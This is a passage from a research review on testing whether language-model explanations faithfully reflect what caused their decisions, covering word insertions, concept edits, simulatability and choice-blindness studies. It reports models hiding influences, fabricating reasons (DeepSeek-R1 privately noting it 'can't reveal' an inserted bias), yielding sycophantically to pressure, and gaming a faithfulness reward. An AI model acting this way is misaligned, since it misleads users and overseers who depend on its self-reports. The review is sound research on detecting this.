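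The theorem doesn't restrict where this information comes from. Suppose a researcher inserts 200 striking words and 800 bland ones. A striking word changes the decision 40 per cent of the time, and a bland one 2.5 per cent of the time. The explainer mentions 90 per cent of striking words and 10 per cent of bland ones, whether or not they changed the decision. In total, 100 words change the decision, and the explanations mention 74 of them, compared with 186 of the other 900. The phi-CCT score is 0.36, not far below the 0.41 of the selective explainer above.

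Yet this explainer has no information about what changed the decision, beyond how striking each word is. A striking word is more likely both to change the decision and to be mentioned, so how striking a word is acts as a common cause. If the researcher analysed striking and bland words separately, the correlation would be zero in each group.

Siegel and colleagues raise a similar possibility in their 2025 paper. If a common-sense question has one natural solution, a capable model will tend to use it, and a model that has learned to write plausible explanations will tend to describe it. The explanation would then be accurate even though the model had not observed its own reasoning, much as Nisbett and Wilson argued about people.

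Cases where the actual cause is implausible are more revealing. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had to judge whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors while another person entered a building. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8 per cent. When the researchers described the building as greyish, it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8 per cent and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Few people would guess that the building's colour mattered, and the explanation does not mention it.

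Another weakness of Phi-CCT is that it depends on how often insertions change the decision. An explainer that always mentions 80 per cent of influential words and 20 per cent of the rest would score 0.60 if half of all insertions change the decision, 0.41 if a tenth do, and 0.17 if only 1.4 per cent do, the rate for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE. When influential words are rare, the score mostly penalises unnecessary mentions, so brief explanations look more faithful than thorough ones.

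To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues vary the length of explanation they ask for, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". At each length, they record the share of influential words and the share of other words that the explanations mention. They plot one share against the other and measure the area under the curve. This area, called F-AUROC, is 0.5 for a model that mentions both kinds of word at the same rate and 1 for a model that separates them perfectly.

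Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Within a family, larger models scored higher, and scores on every measure rose with accuracy on the tasks. These results are encouraging, but larger models are probably also better at guessing which words ought to matter. Siegel and colleagues warn that plausible and faithful explanations seldom conflict on their common-sense tasks, and that the trend may not hold where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

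### Removing objects from pictures

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* applies the same ideas to eight models that accept pictures as well as text. An image editor removed one object, such as a backpack, to produce about 5,300 pairs of pictures. In the picture version of the inserted-word test, a pair fails only if the model's answer changes and neither of its explanations mentions the object, so a pair passes whenever the answer stays the same.

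Scores on this test were high, from 0.86 to 0.96 out of 1, mostly because answers seldom changed. When the model Qwen3.5-9B answered before explaining, removing an object changed its answer only 9.4 per cent of the time in a sample of 500 pictures. It would have scored 0.906 on that sample even if its explanations had never mentioned the object. Its score on the full dataset was 0.960. If answers changed at the same rate there, over 40 per cent of the changed answers had explanations that didn't mention the missing object.

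The correlational version shows a much clearer difference between the models' two ways of explaining. Explanations given after the answer averaged 0.303 on one dataset and 0.264 on the other, while reasoning given before the answer averaged 0.200 and 0.129. The later explanations scored higher in all 16 comparisons.

This doesn't show that models have better access to their reasons after answering, because an explainer that can see the answer may mention whichever objects fit it. As a control, the study had the same editor process the picture with instructions to preserve everything in it. This is a matched null, an edit made in the same way as the real one but carrying no information about the object. When Qwen3.5-9B answered first, its probabilities shifted by an average of 0.035 for the control and 0.096 for the real removal. When it reasoned first, the figures were 0.079 and 0.138, so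 more than half of the shift occurred even when nothing was removed. Shifts unrelated to the object weaken the correlation however faithful the explanations are, which may account for part of the gap between explaining before and after answering.

### Training models to mention what mattered

A measure of faithfulness can also be a training target. In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues used one to train two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. The word had changed the answer in half of the examples, so a model that always mentioned it, or never did, would average 0.5. In a separate version of the training, a statement suggesting a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", replaced the inserted word.

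The table gives phi-CCT scores for models that the researchers trained and tested on the same kind of edit.

| Edit | Model | Before training | After training | After training, on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | Llama 3.1 | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Inserted word | Qwen3 | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Someone's opinion | Llama 3.1 | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Someone's opinion | Qwen3 | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

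Training on one kind of edit did little for the other. The largest gain was Llama 3.1's score on inserted words, which rose from 0.048 to 0.178 after training on opinions. (The paper's discussion describes this transfer as going the other way, but its table of results shows that training on inserted words raised the score on opinions only to 0.057.)

Cheah and colleagues hope that the models learn to identify what influenced them and disclose it, but a model could earn most of the reward for opinions by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matches the teacher's. If the teacher favours a wrong answer and the model gives it, the teacher's opinion probably changed the model's decision. This rule requires only the prompt and the decision, and it would work on almost any dataset, which could be why Qwen3 did so well on unfamiliar ones. No such rule is available for inserted words, and the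 scores for those on unfamiliar datasets stayed below 0.1.

The reward also depends only on whether the word appears, not on how the explanation uses it. One question concerned Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions. Inserting "tutorially" into one of the options made Llama 3.1 switch to the option about making sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model explained that Remy would not worry about whether they were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward even though it dismisses the word that changed the decision and contradicts the model's own answer.

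Training may have changed the decisions as well as the explanations. The researchers labelled which words were influential before training began and didn't update the labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that the scores may have risen partly because the model's decisions moved closer to the old labels. A comparison like Guo and colleagues', which checked explanations against both old and new behaviour, would help show whether this happened. The explanations also became shorter, particularly when they omitted the word. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention a word unnecessarily, but they tell the reader less.

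In another experiment, the researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. For inserted words, training raised the correlation between Qwen3's answers and the truth from 0.239 to 0.552. The trained models still failed to mention influential words in their ordinary explanations, which suggests that detecting an influence and reporting it are separate skills.

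In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) improved scores without any training. In their best method, a program used the network's attention, roughly how much weight it gives to each word, to pick the five most important words in the input. The model then rewrote its explanation using that list. Over three rounds, the share of explanations that omitted an influential inserted word fell from 54.81 to 36.02 per cent. But they counted only cases where the decision had changed, so the score did not penalise explanations for mentioning extra words. Any real improvement in faithfulness would also be partly due to the outside program, which supplied information that the first explanation had left out.

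### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that all of these tests measure only self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A network might use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and the two outputs could still be consistent. They regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

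Parcalabescu and Frank support the argument by running several tests on 11 models and five tasks. For LLaMA 2-7b on e-SNLI, between 1 and 65 per cent of explanations passed, depending on the test. If all the tests measured the same property, we would expect more agreement. GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, scored close to 0 or 100 per cent on the tests of its chain of thought, because the edits had almost no effect on its answers. They also found no clear relation between self-consistency and size for models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. However, they used 100 examples per task, far fewer than the 20,000 insertions per dataset in the 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues.

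Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output's probability when the word joins various combinations of the other words. Parcalabescu and Frank divide each value by the total size of all the values, and average the results over the words of the output. This gives one list of contributions for the answer, C(P), and one for the explanation, C(E). The score is

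CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance between C(P) and C(E)

Suppose that three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. The score is (0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06)/0.46, or about 0.46. If both lists were the same, the score would be 1.

CC-SHAP gives more detail than a pass or a fail, and it shows which words contribute differently to the answer and the explanation. In one example, the researchers inserted the word "outside" into a question. In every model except GPT-2, the words' contributions to the answer stayed about the same, while their contributions to the explanation changed. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the worry that an inserted word can affect the explanation separately from any effect on the answer.

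Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency. It also does not assess the content of the explanation. In the lending example, the sentence "income is sufficient" might depend on the applicant's postcode exactly as much as the approval does, in which case the explanation would score 1 despite being false.

Siegel and colleagues replied to the criticism in 2024. They argue that if inserting a word changes the probabilities of a model's answers, the model's reasoning does depend on that word in that context, and we can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that looking inside the network does not guarantee a better test. One method was designed to detect knowledge in a model's internal activity, but later work found that it often picked up unrelated features.

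The reply is right about the decision. On an interventionist account, we can establish that a word caused a decision without knowing which parameters were involved, just as a drug trial can establish that a drug works before anyone knows how. Faithfulness also doesn't require the answer and the explanation to share parameters. The criticism is stronger against the claim that a model has access to the causes of its decisions. When an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the decision, the model may have drawn on the word's influence, or it may only have noticed an unusual word in the prompt.

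## Tests that change whole concepts or predict new decisions

Models usually explain a decision by citing something broader than a single word, such as a patient's symptoms or a job applicant's experience. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests explanations by changing whole concepts in the question.

Their first example is a choice between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 of 100. One explanation for the first choice cited the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, and one for the second cited the older candidate's experience. The explanation changed with the decision, so it would pass a dependence test, even though no explanation mentioned gender.

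### From concepts to a faithfulness score

The method has five steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as "the wealth status of the individuals". It suggests other values for each concept and sorts the concepts into categories such as behaviour and identity.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question to change one concept, either by replacing its value or by removing the information altogether. Its instructions are to leave everything else alone.
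3. The model under test answers the original question and each rewritten one 50 times. The causal concept effect (CE) measures how far its answers shift.
4. GPT-4o reads the explanations for the original question and judges which concepts they present as influential. A concept's explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present it this way.
5. The question's faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts.

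The formula for the causal concept effect is

CE = (1/n) Σ KL(P′ ‖ P), where KL(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(y) ln[P′(y)/P(y)]

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, P′(y) is its probability after an edit, and n is the number of edits to the concept. In the nursing example, swapping the genders changed one candidate's probability from 0.26 to 0.70 and the other's from 0.74 to 0.30. The effect is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, while the EE of gender is 0.

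Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of these probabilities, so Matton and colleagues pool information across questions. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. They also pool the faithfulness scores, because a correlation over a few concepts is unreliable.

They sampled 30 questions from each of two datasets. BBQ contains ambiguous questions that invite a stereotyped judgement about one of two people, and MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90 per cent credible intervals.

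| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| MedQA | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, scored highest on both, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence.

### A concealed influence

One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man who signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must identify who is generally incompetent.

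GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the question was rewritten to leave out the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, even though the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had therefore helped to cause the original answer, but none of its explanations included this. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to avoid such judgements when a question mentions social identity.

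| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Correlating the three pairs of figures for GPT-4o directly gives −0.50. Pooling them with the other questions raises this to the published score of −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a substantial effect.

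The two models gave nearly the same explanation, citing what the men were doing. GPT-3.5 scored higher because the men's actions had more influence on its decisions. Across the whole dataset, both models' explanations consistently cited behaviour and omitted identity, whatever had influenced the answer. Explanations that follow a fixed pattern like this score well on questions where behaviour happens to affect the answer, just as the postcode explainer in the lending example is accurate in a town where most approved applicants have listed postcodes.

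The score also ignores the size of the effects. In a question about which of two office workers is productive, no concept had an effect above 0.03 on GPT-4o or Claude, yet their explanations, which always cited the workers' activities, scored 0.80 and 0.82. The separate CE and EE figures are more informative than the correlation. For a medical question about a collapsed cheerleader, they show that Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32, but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

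### Are concept edits clean interventions?

Matton and colleagues state that the method assumes each edit changes only one concept, but edits sometimes change more. In a question about a Black man and a White woman, GPT-4o was supposed to change only their races but also changed their genders, so the measured effect could have come from either change. The researchers noticed this and relabelled the concept "social identities".

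Changing one concept alone can also produce an impossible case. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to medical records, it changed a woman's age from her sixties to her thirties but kept the record that she had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model might react to this contradiction, for instance by treating the record as a mistake, and the edit would then affect the decision through something other than the patient's age. The impossibility alone is not necessarily a problem, because Woodward's theory allows interventions that never occur in nature.

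Removing a concept and replacing it are also different interventions, and as with total cholesterol, the size of the effect depends on how one changes the variable. Removing the men's wealth from the bake-sale question showed that mentioning wealth discouraged GPT-4o from choosing anyone. Swapping their wealth showed that both GPT models were more likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich. A single CE figure averages the first effect, which concerns caution, with the second, which concerns bias.

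Editing concepts one at a time can also miss a redundant cause. If two details in a question both reveal a person's gender, removing only one may not change the decision. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated and suggest editing several at once.

Concept edits have one advantage over inserted words. GPT-4o scores only explanations written for the original question, so an edit cannot be mentioned just because it stands out.

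Concept edits are usually better proportioned too. A question may convey gender through "man", "he" and "his", and replacing one of these words would leave the others in place. A concept edit changes them together, at the level of detail that explanations tend to use. However, GPT-4o sets that level, and the method doesn't check it. In the cheerleader's case, "vital signs" covers both her blood pressure and her pulse. Removing both cannot show which one mattered, and an explanation that cited the wrong one could still count as mentioning her vital signs.

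### Deriving a prediction from an explanation

Researchers can also test an explanation by what it implies about other cases. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) used logic to derive these implications in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. Their task was natural language inference, as in e-SNLI, but their main experiments used a picture instead of a premise sentence.

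Suppose the picture shows a dog and the hypothesis is "A cat is sleeping". The model answers "contradiction" and explains that a dog is not a cat. The method replaces "cat" with "dog", so the new hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping". If the model answered "contradiction" because the animals differed, it should now answer "entailment". If it still answers "contradiction", the method counts the explanation as unfaithful.

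The derivation assumes that the stated reason was sufficient to explain the answer. If the dog in the picture is running, the new hypothesis is also false, and the model should reject it. The original explanation would then fail the test even though it gave a real reason, because it gave only one of the two reasons for the contradiction.

Sia and colleagues also criticised the noise test of Wiegreffe and colleagues. They argued that if changing the label is enough to change the explanation, such a test will give a high score whether or not the explanation was faithful. The same objection applies to the plain dependence test.

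To compare measures, they built a decision-only explainer, a generator that received only the answer. Their own measure gave it −0.245, compared with 0.126 for a generator that also received the picture and the hypothesis. A measure based on the noise test ranked the two in the same order, at 0.630 and 0.788. A third measure scored how well the explanations helped another model guess the answer, which explanations written from the answer can easily give away. It slightly favoured the decision-only explainer, at 0.068 to 0.047.

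### Normalised simulatability gain

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and the model's explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to an altered question. Counterfactual simulation reduces the problem that Sia and colleagues found, because an explanation that merely repeats the old answer does not reveal the new one.

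Mayne and colleagues use counterfactual simulation to define normalised simulatability gain (NSG). Let A₀ be the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The result is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produce. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised accuracy from 70.37 to 81.19 per cent, a gain of 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, so the NSG is 36.5 per cent. A score of zero means explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

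The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of its seven datasets consist of records, such as a patient's test results or an employee's job details, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. They paired records that differed in one or two features. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as observers, and the results are averaged over all five.

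| Family | NSG of each model (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: 11.0; 1.7B: 15.8; 4B: 24.2; 8B: 29.2; 14B: 33.9; 32B: 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 17.5; 4B: 36.5; 12B: 33.7; 27B: 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | nano: 32.8; mini: 34.3; GPT-5.2: 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku: 26.8; Sonnet: 33.8; Opus: 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: 30.8; Pro: 28.4 |

On average, every model's explanations helped the observer. The smallest models' explanations helped least, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Scores varied much more by subject, from 42.8 per cent on diabetes records to 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices scored −30.4 per cent, meaning an observer would have done better without them.

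Scores fall well below 100 per cent partly because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even an observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8 per cent. The actual NSG was 35.6 per cent, still far below that estimate.

Some of the gain may have little to do with whether the explanations give the model's actual reasons. Without explanations, the observers too often expected the model to change its answer. One observer predicted a change in 38.8 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20.4 per cent. Any confident argument for the original answer might have a similar effect, by making that answer seem less likely to change.

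### Explanations borrowed from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would work as well as a model's own. They replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The comparison used up to three of the strongest models in each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanations (%) | NSG with other models' explanations (%) | Difference (points) |
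|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

Borrowed explanations produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was information that another model could supply without access to the one that made the decision.

The remaining difference is small but consistent, and one case shows how it can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The new question described a similar employee with more education and longer service, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five observers predicted this change when given GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did when given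 Claude's.

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the general hypothesis that a model interpreting itself can use internal information that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. If models had no such advantage, one might expect borrowed explanations to work equally well.

Other factors could account for the difference, however. The models that wrote the borrowed explanations were explaining their own answers, and they had no information about how the other model answered other questions. An outsider with that information might have matched or beaten the model's own explanation.

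A model may also have general habits that affect both its decisions and its explanations. If GPT-5.2 learned in training to treat length of service as important, it may give it a lot of weight when deciding and mention it readily when explaining. Its explanations would then predict its behaviour better than Claude's explanations would, even if nothing from the particular decision reached the explanation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises similar possibilities about other experiments, where a model might report stored knowledge about itself or work out its behaviour by simulating its own response. It could do either without monitoring the process that produced the decision.

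The order of writing could also matter. Mayne and colleagues varied whether models gave the answer or the explanation first, and an explanation written first may have shaped the answer. Access to a model's private reasoning text could also contribute to the advantage, but it cannot fully explain it, because the Gemma 3 models do not produce such text and still had an advantage.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave the outsider the same evidence as the model. An AI agent first looked for odd behaviour and tested possible causes by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. The error appeared in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the misleading names had caused it.

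The researchers then trained two models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether such edits would change a target model's behaviour. For each target, they trained both models on the same 23,944 examples of its behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Both predicted nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which was not trained on these examples and was given only the conversation.

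Other results are mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain its own computations did so better than other models trained to explain that model, even when the others were more capable. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* found that models judged their own sampling temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile, or may appear on varied tasks only after much more training. At present, better predictions from a model's own explanation are weak evidence of causal access.

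### Which changes does a prediction cover?

A correct prediction about one altered case shows that the stated relationship held for that alteration. To judge the relationship's invariance, we need to know which changes the test included. Mayne and colleagues changed at most two features in their main experiment on the records. When they allowed differences of up to five features, Qwen 3 32B's NSG fell steadily. They think distant cases are a poor test because the observer must guess what else the model believes. This is reasonable, but it means the published gains measure how well explanations work close to the original case.

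They drew new cases from existing records to avoid contradictions like the woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later, but this choice has a drawback too. Related features tend to go together in existing records, so an explanation that cites the wrong one can still predict new decisions well.

This effect can be large in the lending model. Suppose that no applicant has a guarantor, so only the postcode affects the decision, and that the decision-only explainer always falsely attributes the decision to income. Of 100 new applicants, 50 have a listed postcode, and 45 of these have a high income. Of the other 50, only 5 have a high income. An observer who believes the explanations will predict approval for high earners and refusal for everyone else, and will be right about 90 applicants. If the same observer would be right about 60 without the explanations, the NSG is (0.90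 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 75 per cent. That would be about twice the highest overall score of any model in the study.

Now suppose a researcher assigns each applicant a high or low income by tossing a coin. The observer will predict only 50 of the 100 decisions correctly, and if accuracy without explanations is still 60 per cent, the NSG falls to −25 per cent. The relationship between income and approval was stable across the records but not invariant under interventions on income. Pairs of applicants who differed only in income would also have exposed the false explanation. Mayne and colleagues' data may include such pairs, but only where they happen to occur in the records. Concept edits can create them as needed but may produce unrealistic cases. Because the two designs have opposite weaknesses, an explanation that does well on both has better support than one that does well on only one.

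The score also depends on the observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had two language models predict answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations improved the weaker observer's accuracy by an average of 30 to 32 percentage points and the stronger one's by 15 to 16. When the alteration added background facts, the stronger observer was already right 63 per cent of the time without an explanation, compared with 41 per cent for the weaker one, so it had less to gain. The kind of alteration also affected the results. These differences can arise even when the explanations and the causes of the decisions stay the same.

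### Is predictive success enough?

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by how well it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, so an NSG of 100 per cent would mean perfect faithfulness. Karvonen and colleagues argue for a similar standard on practical grounds, since nobody can check an explanation against causes that are usually unknown, but anyone can edit a prompt and see what happens. They define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that such experiments can test, rather than as an account of the model's internal computation.

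Hong and Roth more cautiously ask whether explanations are useful for prediction even if they are not strictly faithful. One reason to separate usefulness from faithfulness is that an explanation can predict well and still leave out a cause. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a chain of thought may omit a hint that influenced the answer and still contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce that answer. The paper regards some of these omissions as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness, since a short text cannot list every influence. Leaving out a hint that made a real difference would be unfaithful by Barez and colleagues' stricter definition.

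Conversely, a true explanation may not help predict new decisions. In one moral dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was faithful, but an observer could not use it to predict the next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG does not allow for explanations that express uncertainty.

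A deeper objection is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. The two lenders check postcodes and guarantors in opposite orders, but an explanation that gave the wrong order would still predict all their decisions. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues similarly that even if a scientific model reliably predicts a natural phenomenon and an explanation describes the model correctly, the phenomenon may not have the structure described.

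On an interventionist view, each side is right about a different claim. The claim that the postcode caused an approval is about what would happen under interventions, so successful predictions are the right kind of evidence for it. They must include cases that separate the postcode from income and whatever else usually accompanies it. If the explanation keeps predicting correctly in those cases, demanding further proof that the decision depends on the postcode would be unreasonable. But a claim about the order in which a lender checks its facts, or about whether the actual reason influenced the explanation, needs evidence other than predictions of the lender's decisions.

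## Tests that change the decision or the reasoning text separately

An edit to the question can affect the decision and the explanation separately. To avoid this, some researchers leave the question unchanged and edit either what the model reads about its own decision or the reasoning text that comes before the decision.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tried this with people. They asked participants to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

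*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people read pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. On 4 of each person's 20 trials, the next page showed the rejected response labelled as their choice. Participants detected 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a passage explaining why Lucifer is associated with Venus. After the swap, they praised the other passage as "specific and accurate" and repeated its claim about the brightest object in the sky.

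Some people who did not object still gave reasons that fit the response they had actually chosen. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory. Something about the original choice influenced these explanations despite the false report, so a test that counts only objections would miss this influence.

Wu then tested fifteen language models from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged 200 pairs, giving its choice and its reasons. The user's next message depended on the condition:

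- **Choice blindness:** the user calmly said that the model had preferred the response it had in fact rejected, and asked it to elaborate.
- **Sycophancy:** the user reported the choice correctly but called the other response much better and urged the model to reconsider.
- **Control:** the user reported the choice correctly and applied no pressure.

The model's first answer stayed in the conversation throughout. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false report at most 1.5 per cent of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent of trials. Models gave way to social pressure far more often, at a median rate of 91.4 per cent across the 13 models for which Wu had clean data.

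In a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the user in 99 of 100 cases. In the remaining case, it first dismissed Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive", but when told that it had preferred A, it explained that A was "focused, clear, and relevant".

Correcting the user is only weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the model can reread its earlier answer. Wu therefore ran another version in which the first answer gave a label but no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false reports rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, although its label was still in the conversation. Acceptance rose significantly in four models and fell in one, and six models detected nearly every false report with or without the reasons.

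Wu's design comes close to an intervention on the stated decision, because the two responses were the same in every condition. When a model accepts the false report, its explanation follows the decision it was told about, not the one it made. Such an explanation would pass a plain dependence test, as it would when a researcher overwrites D. A model that corrected the user and repeated its original reasons would fail the same test.

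A model might accept the false report because it treats the user's message as a request to argue for A, or because it looks again and decides that A is better, so acceptance doesn't have to be a failure of memory. Models accepted the false report more often when their first choice had disagreed with the human raters' preference, and Wu treats such disagreement as a sign that the first choice was weak. But even if a model did change its mind, its reasons would support the new choice and would not explain the first.

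### Inserting a reason and asking about it

In choice blindness experiments, nobody knows why the person or model made the original choice, so Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, supplied the reason themselves. They asked three models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had an item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein.

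The researchers then inserted into the model's private reasoning a sentence telling it to leave that item out. An "extreme" version said to avoid Einstein because he was human and the writer hated humans. A "plausible" version said that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The model continued from the sentence as if it had written it, then produced its list. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

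They sorted the replies into three categories. A disclosure gave the inserted reason as the model's own. A fabrication gave another specific reason, for instance that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century. An evasion was vague, such as a remark that there are many great scientists to choose from.

| Model | Inserted reason | Lists that still included the item | Replies that disclosed the reason |
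|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted sentence, over 99 per cent of lists included the item, so the sentences had a large effect on the decision. Averaged over the three models, 92 per cent of replies failed to disclose the extreme reason and 60 per cent the plausible one, counting both fabrications and evasions.

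The true rates of disclosure may be somewhat higher. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question only when the list had changed, but they report 30,000 follow-up replies, as many as the lists written after an insertion. If that total includes lists that still contained Einstein, some replies had no omission to explain. In that case, if all the disclosures came from changed lists, DeepSeek-R1's rate would be 35.3/56.4, or about 63 per cent, for plausible reasons, but still only about 7 per cent for extreme ones.

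This experiment is stronger than a dependence test because the researchers know what caused the omission. The question was the same with and without the inserted sentence, so the sentence made the difference, and the researchers could check whether the explanation cited it. The explanation "Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century" would pass a dependence test because it fits a list without Einstein, but in this experiment it counts as a fabrication.

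The models may have had access to the reason even when they did not disclose it. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones, although both were in the same place in its reasoning. Training against hateful language could explain the difference. In one conversation, DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning about the follow-up question referred to the earlier resentment of humanity and added, "I can't reveal that irrational bias." The model then talked about Einstein's dates in its reply. The inserted reason had clearly influenced the process that produced the explanation, even though the explanation left it out. The system prompt stated that users could not see the model's reasoning, which may have encouraged the model to withhold the reason.

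Disclosure would not establish much about introspection either, because the inserted sentence is ordinary text that the model may have read. The reply also depends on where the text appears. When Hao and colleagues put an instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, DeepSeek-R1 left him out and correctly said that the user had asked for this. With the same instruction in its private reasoning, the model treated the omission as its own decision and gave an unrelated historical justification.

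### Deferred commitment

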